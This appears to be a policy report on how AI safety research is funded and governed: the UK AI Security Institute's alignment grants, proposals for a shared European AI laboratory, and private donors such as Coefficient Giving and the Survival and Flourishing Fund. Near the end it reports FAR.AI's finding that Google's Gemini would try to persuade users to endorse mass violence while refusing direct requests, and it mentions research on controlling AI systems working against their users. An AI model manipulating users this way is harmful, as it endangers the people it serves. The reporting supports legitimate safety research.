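Canada's safety institute contributed C$1 million through CIFAR, according to the Government of Canada (2025). That was about 3% of the fund at launch and far less than Canada's later pledge to LawZero. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the present total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so readers can't work out from it how much of the fund comes from companies.

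Pooling makes sense for a best-shot good when nobody knows who will make the discovery. The fund made about 60 grants, averaging £450,000. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has an independent 2% chance of an important breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is then 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Canada's million alone would have paid for roughly one project, with a 2% chance. However, if all 60 projects relied on the same mistaken idea, they would fail together, so the fund needs to support different approaches as well as many projects.

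The institute seems to have looked for a variety of topics, including computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Two of its seven expert advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, particularly welcome its interest in provable guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that a method works. Universities can do much of this research without a frontier model or a huge computing budget, and companies have less reason to do it.

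According to Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026), the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Fewer than one in 13 succeeded. One grant went to LawZero for Scientist AI. Winners received between £50,000 and £1 million, and could also get computing time and advice from the institute's scientists. The fund also offers introductions to investors who want to sell alignment products. Any resulting products may be useful, but they would be private or club goods.

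The advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but the institute ran the expert review and presumably made the final decisions on grants. It is important to know who decided because of the advisers' other roles. Two of the advisers are Bengio, whose laboratory won a grant, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. They may well have stepped aside from any decision that involved their own organisations, and publishing who decided each grant would show whether they did.

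### Can OpenAI steer the fund?

According to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. Reviewers had already vetted a large pool of proposals, and the money allowed the fund to accept more of them. Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, helps administer the grant.

At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. If the fund had ranked its proposals before the money arrived, the top 48 would have won anyway and OpenAI would have paid for the next 12. OpenAI thus affected how many projects won but had little influence over which ones.

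This protection is weaker in a later round. Staff who hope for another gift know what the last donor likes, and might favour cryptography over, say, a study of how companies hide safety failures, even if no one at OpenAI asked them to. A donor could also leave if it disliked the results. With 16 backers, the fund could survive the loss of any one of them, though losing a fifth of its money would hurt.

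The institute also needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's unreleased models, so OpenAI is both a donor to the fund and a subject of the institute's research. METR avoids this overlap by refusing company money. The institute could do the same for its fund, at a cost of at least £5.6 million, or it could accept only gifts that companies pay in advance for several rounds and cannot withdraw.

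Public donors have similar ties to AI companies. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project.

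The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but the fund's website later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and that there would be other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its scarcest asset. Their concern is reasonable, since the people best able to judge a proposal on AI control are the ones who should be testing models. But their knowledge also makes the institute a much better judge of proposals than an ordinary grants office.

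### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the government had included bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore, so its official remit did narrow.

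The technical agenda is harder to compare because the institute has never published one fixed list. Its tests in April 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems. The research areas on its website in June 2026 also included alignment, control and human influence.

Grants are a better measure of what changed with the institute's name. One programme that began before the change funded 20 projects on protecting society's systems from AI-related failures, at up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund and the £27 million Alignment Project after the change. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the Challenge Fund in terms of national security and misuse, but alignment is a safety subject by almost any definition. So the institute did not abandon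 the danger of losing control of AI when it took its new name. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems have the most reason to complain.

The US government was more hostile to the old agenda. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute no longer listed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" among the expected skills, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation under the guise of national security.

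A year later, President Trump ordered the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The US government therefore continued testing models after dropping the word "safety", with priorities closer to the administration's own.

### Ministers, Parliament and the agenda

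The renaming is the clearest evidence that British ministers can steer the institute's research. They can also do so less visibly, because DSIT can change allocations during the year under its 2026/27 spending plans, and ministers decide where to move unspent money.

The institute's leaders have been close to ministers. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her two roles gave the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister. They also meant a senior scientist had to judge AI models while helping to carry out the government's AI policy.

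That policy includes close ties with the companies the institute tests. The October announcement of new money for the institute also included plans for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That maximum is more than three times the institute's planned annual budget before the increase. Ministers would find a damning report on either company awkward, and the institute's staff are surely aware of this.

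On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, who published the letter the next day. The institute warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning was blunt, but it also suited a prime minister who was calling for an international agreement on AI that same day. A warning that contradicted government policy would be a better test of the institute's independence.

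Defenders of public bodies reply that ministers have to answer for their choices and that Parliament votes on the money. MPs questioned the institute in October 2026, in the same session as whistleblowers and AI companies, and published their list of ten gaps five weeks later. No elected body has comparable power over a private foundation that changes its priorities. But the institute is a very small item in the budgets MPs approve, and they can't easily judge research they aren't allowed to read.

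The state can also do work that no donation could pay for, such as testing a model against classified knowledge of how a hostile state attacks power grids. This is probably the best argument for having a state laboratory as well as independent ones, although such work is also what the institute is least able to publish. The institute also has priority access to British public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which few charities could match.

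In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, judged that political support for Britain's AI safety work had weakened. It gave $100,000 to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for polling and publicity to defend the AI Security Institute. The extra £120 million suggests that the threat to the institute has passed for now, though it is hard to say whether the campaign contributed.

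Parliament's oversight of the institute reflects only what British voters might want. People in other countries share the risks the institute studies but have no vote on what it investigates or keeps secret.

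## Proposals for a shared international AI laboratory

A laboratory run by several countries would give more of the people exposed to AI's risks a say in the research. Supporters usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the phrase for at least three quite different institutions. In December 2026 seven European countries launched a joint laboratory of this general kind, with far less money than the budget in the most detailed proposal.

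### How CERN works

CERN has 25 member states. Each has one vote on the Council, which approves the budget and appoints the director-general. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total and has one vote, as Estonia does.

This steady income lets CERN plan decades ahead. The Council may decide around 2028 whether to build a new collider for about 15 billion Swiss francs, and most of the money would come from the regular annual budget, according to CERN.

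CERN's founding convention rules out military work and obliges the laboratory to make its scientific results generally available. This makes its science a public good by treaty, and even countries that have never paid anything can read its findings on the Higgs boson. Members pay anyway, partly because they get benefits that free riders don't, such as posts for their physicists and contracts for their companies. CERN keeps the rights to some of the technology its staff invent, but it put its World Wide Web software in the public domain in 1993.

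### Three designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that governments might create, two of which would not be laboratories. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on climate. The UN's new scientific panel now does something similar. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance.

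The AI Safety Project is the proposal most like CERN. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could work on technical ways to reduce risk. Ho and colleagues' two main concerns were that AI companies might not grant enough access to their models and that moving safety researchers out of those companies might not be worthwhile. Researchers who moved to the joint project would depend on companies to read their papers, and would give up the influence they sometimes have over how a company trains its next model.

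The Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to AI. It would be modelled on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of poorer countries. The Collaborative could buy or develop AI systems, price them fairly and pay for the training and infrastructure that people need to use them. Ho and colleagues doubted that this would be an effective way to promote development, because the obstacles are much more fundamental than a lack of access to a model.

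They also suggested, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could offer its technology as a reward to countries that sign a safety agreement. This would work only if the Collaborative could withhold the technology from countries that don't sign, so the technology would have to be a club good.

A third design is a laboratory that builds frontier models for its members. The Collaborative would come close to this if it developed its own systems, but later proposals make building these models the main purpose.

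| Design | What it would supply | Kind of good | What it needs from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Methods, tests and findings | Public good once published; mostly best-shot | Access to their strongest models |
| Spreading access | Use of models, computing time, training | Mostly private goods at a subsidised price; a club good if only signatories qualify | Models to buy or license |
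| Frontier models for members | Models and the knowledge of how to build them | Public good if it releases the weights; otherwise a club good | Chips, and staff willing to leave |

None of the three can make a careless developer adopt a safety method. The governance organisation or national governments would have to address that weakest-link problem.

### A €30 billion blueprint

The most detailed plan for a laboratory of the third kind comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

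Full members would vote and could use the laboratory's most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and see only its less sensitive work, an arrangement adapted from CERN's associate member and observer categories. Petropoulos and colleagues also want members to make long financial commitments, as CERN's members do when they promise to pay for at least seven years.

The proposal takes its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, and agencies modelled on it. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, usually for five to seven years. Work that could help an attacker would instead go to in-house teams at a secure site, with very little outside collaboration.

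The rules for releasing models have three stages:

- At first, the laboratory would publish the weights of its models for anyone to use.
- Once open release became too dangerous, it would license the weights to approved companies, which would help to pay for its programmes.
- For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell access to the answers.

The laboratory would supply a public good only while its models were fairly weak. Withholding stronger models may be the right policy, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but it makes the plan much less like CERN than its name suggests.

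The stages also create a conflict of interest. Open weights bring in no licence fees, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues expect that selling access could earn more than the programmes cost, with member countries sharing the benefit. Representatives of those countries would approve major decisions about release, so they would have a financial reason to judge a model too dangerous to publish but safe enough to sell access to. An independent board of experts would advise them but could not overrule them.

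Spending would have to continue after the first three years, because AI chips last about four years on average. If chips made up half of the €25 billion for data centres (a share invented for illustration), replacing them would cost about €3.1 billion a year. That is more than double what CERN's members pay each year for all of CERN.

### What exists in December 2026

The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission. It will be a nonprofit laboratory based on open science, for research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs too much computing for a university. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should begin work in the second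 quarter of 2027.

EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD and the German cloud provider Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. That would be enough to train Ai2's largest Olmicro model more than 4,600 times. This is a lot of computing power for a research institute but little for a frontier developer such as Elon Musk's xAI, which had about 100,000 chips in one data centre in 2024.

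If the €1 billion covers the same five years as the private pledges, that is about €200 million a year, a fiftieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for. The comparison is a little unfair to EFAI, because most of their money would go on data centres and EFAI expects to use public ones. Even without data centres, their plan would cost at least eight times as much per year as EFAI.

Private partners may supply up to four-fifths of EFAI's seed money. Both named partners sell computing and could gain if the laboratory increases demand for it, as NVIDIA can from Ai2's free models. Petropoulos and colleagues would give companies only an advisory role in governance. EFAI needs a similar rule to choose its research questions freely, because it could hardly carry on as planned if it lost most of its seed money.

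The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the European Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025, is a virtual institute that connects existing researchers and resources. Like the other projects that people mention alongside a CERN for AI, it is not a joint laboratory. It focuses mainly on the use of AI in science. Reddel and Pataki complain in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals for a CERN for AI had the same narrow focus. The Centre for Future Generations nevertheless told the Commission that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a larger CERN for AI.

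Current AI is a grant-making foundation launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), its backers include the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation, and it works on datasets and open-source tools. These can be public goods in the economist's sense, as long as the datasets are open.

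The EU is also seeking bidders to build up to seven "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. These would supply chip time, which is a private good. The chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

The largest figures in the news for Current AI and the gigafactories are several times the sums promised, while the gap is much smaller for EFAI.

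| Project | Largest figure | Firmer commitments |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | More than €1 billion | €800 million in private pledges over five years |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years, a fundraising goal | $400 million at launch |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion |

The goal for Current AI comes from Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). Even the firmer commitments are promises made at launch, before the projects had spent much, if anything. The same is true of Canada and Germany's pledge of up to C$300 million to LawZero, the other large joint effort by middle-sized powers.

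### Where the comparison with CERN fails

The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* calls the CERN model a "proven blueprint" and argues for a single European research centre for AI. CERN proves that governments can share an expensive laboratory for seventy years, but it had some advantages that an AI laboratory would lack.

CERN can publish nearly everything because its discoveries have little direct military use, and its convention covers publication in one sentence. A frontier model can help with cyberattacks and perhaps with biological weapons, so a joint AI laboratory would have to decide what to withhold, and from which members. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore propose two security tiers and three stages of release.

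CERN also has no commercial rivals, though China is considering a collider similar to the one CERN wants to build, and a CERN brochure quotes a warning by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi that this could put the laboratory's future at risk. No company will offer a particle physicist several times the salary to work on a better collider, but an AI laboratory would have to compete with companies for staff. Microsoft hired the leaders of Ai2's model-building teams in a single month. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore want a legal form that allows high pay, and note that the EU's AI Office has struggled to attract well-known technical staff.

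The economic case for a shared AI laboratory also differs from the case for CERN. No single European country had enough reason to pay for CERN alone. Frontier models are not undersupplied in this way, because several companies already build them at enormous expense, and many supporters of a joint laboratory think those companies are going too fast.

The CERN argument is much better suited to safety research that nobody can sell. It also fits EFAI's stated purpose, if EFAI pursues ideas that companies neglect. Supporters of a joint frontier laboratory need another argument, such as that governments should control powerful models or that Europe should not depend on American and Chinese ones. Petropoulos and colleagues make that case, giving European competitiveness and security as aims alongside trustworthy AI. Those are reasonable aims for European taxpayers, but people elsewhere would share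 only some of the benefits.

### Would it make the race faster?

A joint frontier laboratory would be one more developer trying to build more capable models. Its discoveries could also leak, or reach companies through staff who leave. Ho and colleagues had a similar worry about the Collaborative, because a system good enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be built on a very capable general model, which would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

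Supporters answer that secure sites and staged release would contain the most hazardous work. Ho and colleagues add that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could ease a race between great powers, because falling behind would matter less to each of them. It would also give experts a head start in studying the threats that other systems will soon pose.

Security measures can reduce leaks, but they do not change the number of other developers. In the earlier example of ten developers, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, the total risk was about 40%. Adding a very careful joint laboratory with a 0.5% chance leaves the total at about 40%, while replacing two of the ten with it lowers the total to about 34%. Most of the direct safety benefit therefore depends on whether other developers close or merge into the joint laboratory, and the European plans give them little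 reason to do either.

The laboratory could still reduce the risk by finding safety methods that other laboratories adopt. It may need its own frontier models to find some of these methods, which is probably the best safety argument for building such models. With its own models, it would not have to ask a company for access, as METR and the UK AI Security Institute do and as a joint safety project would.

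### Who would control it?

Governments could make sure that the joint laboratory replaces its rivals by banning them. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. In the example above, this would cut the yearly risk of an accident from 40% to 0.5%, if the consortium was as careful as its founders hoped. But it would give one organisation a monopoly on what may be the most powerful technology in the world, and outsiders would have no rival laboratory to check its claims.

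The European blueprint has no such ban and relies on shared control to prevent abuse. National representatives would sit on the board, because Petropoulos and colleagues think open politics is better than the appearance of neutrality with hidden influence. The board could replace the executive director, and members could suspend or expel a country that passed on sensitive technology.

How widely member countries would share control depends on the voting rules. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighting votes partly by how much each country pays, and requiring a supermajority for major decisions. Suppose five members contribute 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the budget, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. If votes are proportional to contributions, the largest member can block any decision alone. If each member has one vote, as at CERN, it takes two to block a decision. Weighted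 votes make it easier to persuade rich countries to join, but would also make it easier for some members than for others to stop a dangerous release.

Neither voting rule gives any power to countries outside the laboratory. Full membership would be limited to trusted allies, so most of the world would have no more say over the laboratory than it has over OpenAI.

### Would it be too slow?

CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. Physicists could wait that long because the laws of nature would not change in the meantime. AI researchers have less time, because the models they study keep changing. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would double more than 16 times during a five-year research programme.

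Petropoulos and colleagues try to avoid delay by keeping member states out of daily decisions and forbidding managers to add layers of hierarchy without the board's permission. They propose making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, an existing kind of EU partnership, which they think would let it act like a start-up. These precautions are sensible, but they apply only after governments have agreed to create the laboratory. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a CERN for AI in July 2024, and EFAI, which is far smaller than the proposed laboratory, should open almost three years later.

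Ho and colleagues see a trade-off between speed and breadth in international standard-setting, and suggest that small groups of leading or like-minded states might handle urgent risks first. A laboratory could also start with a small group and admit more members later. Delay matters more for some research than for others. A test of today's strongest model may be out of date before governments agree on who should run it, while a mathematical method for checking a developer's claims about its model could still be useful after ten years.

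## The donors who pay for AI safety research

Private donors can move much faster than a group of governments. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest private donor to AI safety research, approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. Much of the research outside companies and governments depends on a few such donors. Several of them have also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that independent researchers examine.

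### Who gives how much

Coefficient Giving changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of the field vary, partly because its own totals count different things. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that includes money for malaria, farm animals and housing policy. Its technical AI safety team gave $157 million of the total, up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a higher 2025 figure of $351 million because it also counts security work and fieldbuilding (training researchers and building up organisations).

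If all other private donors gave $150 million to AI safety in 2025, which is a rough guess, Coefficient's share would be 51% by the narrow count and 70% by the broad one. The broad count is the fairer comparison, since the other donors also pay for training and organisations. Both shares would be much smaller if the total included spending by governments and by AI companies' own safety teams.

Coefficient's share has probably grown since. It expected to commit over $1 billion to the same broad portfolio in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025 and more than four times the yearly budget Britain had planned for its AI Security Institute. Yet in March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. It's hard for others to plan around a donor that can change this much in six months.

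The next best-documented donor is Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, mostly for AI. The fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

The AI companies' joint contribution is small. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million that year. Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also contributed to the fund. Ten million dollars is about 1% of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026, though the companies do much more safety research internally.

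| Donor | Main source of the money | A recent or known figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $34.33 million in 2025 | All causes, including pledges that depend on other donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million, announced in 2025 | One programme of AI safety research |
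| Future of Life Institute | Mostly a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin | About $1.5 million in late 2023 | Only its grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | Over $10 million in 2023 | Initial contributions |

The rows can't be added to get a total for the field because they cover different years and purposes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, also give tens of millions of dollars a year.

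### One investigator and one signature

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a possible grant and recommends an amount. Coefficient reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Staff find many opportunities themselves, but they also invite proposals. In 2025 they published a detailed list of technical research directions they wanted to fund. The technical team made more than 200 grants that year, averaging less than $800,000.

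The largest grants have since grown much bigger. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users.

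This system is quick and lets a specialist back an idea that a large committee might reject. But two people's misjudgement can shape a whole line of research. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work, so some good proposals presumably fail because nobody has time to study them.

In his letter, Berger warns of a related danger, the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. The risk seems higher now that Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to bring it bigger plans and helps create organisations it thinks should exist.

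### Several recommenders and a table of values

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the judgement among more people, with twelve recommenders in its 2025 round. Each one stated how much good a project's first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. Software then took the recommenders in turn, each time giving some money to the project that recommender valued most at that point. The fund calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process".

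Suppose three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Chi, each direct $200,000 in steps of $100,000. (The people, projects and numbers are invented.) They have two applications, one for mathematical theory and one for testing models. If a project has already received x dollars, the value of one more dollar is

v(x) = a(1 − x/m)

where a is the value of the first dollar and m is the amount at which more money becomes useless. All three recommenders give the testing project a = 6 and m = $1.2 million. Ana loves the theory project and gives it a = 9 and m = $300,000, while Ben and Chi think it is worthless.

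| Turn | Recommender | Value of theory | Value of testing | The $100,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 9 | 6 | Theory |
| 2 | Ben | 0 | 6 | Testing |
| 3 | Chi | 0 | 5.5 | Testing |
| 4 | Ana | 6 | 5 | Theory |
| 5 | Ben | 0 | 5 | Testing |
| 6 | Chi | 0 | 4.5 | Testing |

The theory project gets $200,000 and the testing project gets $400,000. A committee that averaged the three valuations would have given theory nothing, because theory's average value starts at only 3, while the testing project's is still 3.5 when the committee hands out the last $100,000.

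The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says its grant process should generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2025, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, received a recommendation of $1,607,000. Three recommenders who focused on freedom and the concentration of power accounted for $1,561,000 of it.

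In 2025 the fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's valuations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through this simulated recommender. Many recommenders seem to have liked the project, but few felt strongly about it.

The drawback is that the person most excited about a project may be the most mistaken about it. The fund lets recommenders publicly disown a grant and marks the grant with an asterisk for each one who does, a convention it explained in 2023. In the 2025 list, two recommenders disowned a $667,000 grant to a biotechnology company.

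Conflicts of interest are also common in such a small field. MIRI's president and chief executive were both recommenders in the round that funded MIRI. They were in the main group, which contributed only $46,000 of MIRI's grant, so there is no sign that they steered money to their own organisation. Outsiders can check this because the fund publishes how much each group contributed, though three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous.

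The S-process gives Tallinn a wider range of opinions, but he still decides what to do with his money. He sets values for the recommenders, much as they set values for projects. If he had let Ana direct only $100,000, the theory project would have received $100,000. He can also adjust the final amounts. Under the 2023 rules, funders could talk to recommenders as much as they liked and make grants that the process had not endorsed.

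### When a donor changes direction

A donor can create a line of work from almost nothing. In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a student-run plan for a summer programme in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. Coefficient Giving reports that, by MATS's own count, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would surely have entered the field anyway, but to reach its current size the programme needed funding when it still looked like a side project.

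A newer example is the mathematics institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, opened separate rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each, partly to reach organisations it had not supported before.

Donors can also end work. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several small fields, reportedly including research on whether AI systems could have feelings. Longview has since set up a fund for that research, so the field survived, but it lost access to the largest donor for reasons that had little to do with its results.

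The most abrupt end to funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the exchange, collapsed with it. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it might not honour many of its commitments. Researchers who had taken jobs relying on those promises had to find other money within weeks.

### Investments, families and jobs

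Tallinn led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which now funds AI safety under the name Macroscopic Ventures, also took part. So the people behind three of the five donors in the table, and one outside it, have invested in the same AI company.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

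Staff also move between donors, grantees and companies. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient, left for Anthropic in 2025, and Ajeya Cotra left for METR. Berger disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife had taken a job at MATS, which Coefficient funds.

These ties are on the record, but the claim that any of them has changed a grant or a research result is an inference, and a much weaker claim. The field employed very few people ten years ago, so many of the early donors, founders and researchers were bound to know one another. Still, the ties mean that some donors would lose money, or upset their relatives, if research persuaded governments to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

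### Anthropic's founders and staff as donors

Anthropic is about to become a much larger source of charitable money. It went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Each of its seven founders held about 240 million shares, according to the company's securities filing (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their stakes at about $99 billion before the listing, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. The pledge grew by about 40% because the founders' equity rose in value, and it could shrink as easily if AI shares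 fell.

Sataua notes that Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth roughly $75 billion at the listing valuation. Many employees intend to give as well, but most of them can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Pollard describes nonprofits hoping for money for global health and animal welfare, and quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on the opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. If Anthropic's founders gave a tenth of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient, the field's largest donor, expected to commit in 2026.

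Coefficient is preparing for new money of this kind. It wants to build up organisations now so that they can use later donations well. This is sensible because a laboratory needs time to expand its staff, but it also encourages organisations to grow to a size that only AI wealth could sustain.

### Influence without interference

Dependence on a donor can cause harm even if the donor never interferes. A laboratory might get most of its income from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, and its researchers might conclude that Anthropic should stop training its next model, which would cost those people billions. The researchers may well publish anyway, but their director knows that doing so could shrink next year's budget. That knowledge makes the laboratory a weaker check on Anthropic, even in years when it has no such finding. For the same reason, people distrust drug trials that the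 manufacturer paid for, even when the drug works.

Donors can also change a field just by choosing which groups grow. Suppose half the field's money goes to groups that help companies test and improve their models, and half to groups that want the companies to stop. Donors like both, but they increase the first budget by 30% a year and the second by 10%. After five years the first has grown 3.71-fold and the second 1.61-fold, so the groups that work with companies have about 70% of the money. Even if nobody has suppressed a result or changed their mind, a newcomer would find most of the jobs and experts on one side of the argument.

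Who becomes a donor also matters, because people who believe that Anthropic is good for safety are more likely to join it, and those who joined early are now rich. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that many of the newly wealthy staff belong to, or sympathise with, effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. Whatever one thinks of that movement, donors who share an employer, a social circle and a large financial stake will probably share some blind spots.

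### Grantees that criticise anyway

Tallinn's own grants are the best evidence against the idea that investors in Anthropic will deny money to its opponents. In 2025 his fund recommended more for MIRI than for all but two other organisations, although MIRI wants to stop the work that made his Anthropic investment valuable. The same round included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices and criticises them. In late 2023 his money also went to PauseAI, a campaign to halt the training of the most capable models, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists only $20,000 for it. But Coefficient now gives about 30 times as much as Tallinn's fund, so its choices affect the balance of the field far more.

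METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report a year after Tallinn's fund had recommended a $548,000 grant to METR. That grant was less than 1% of what METR later raised in six months, so METR could risk offending him. Its criticism is therefore weak evidence of how a laboratory with one dominant donor would behave.

FAR.AI provides better evidence about the influence of company money. It found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google helped found the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's main supporters. So at least one grantee has embarrassed a company linked to one of its funders, although that funder probably supplies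 a small part of the grantee's income.

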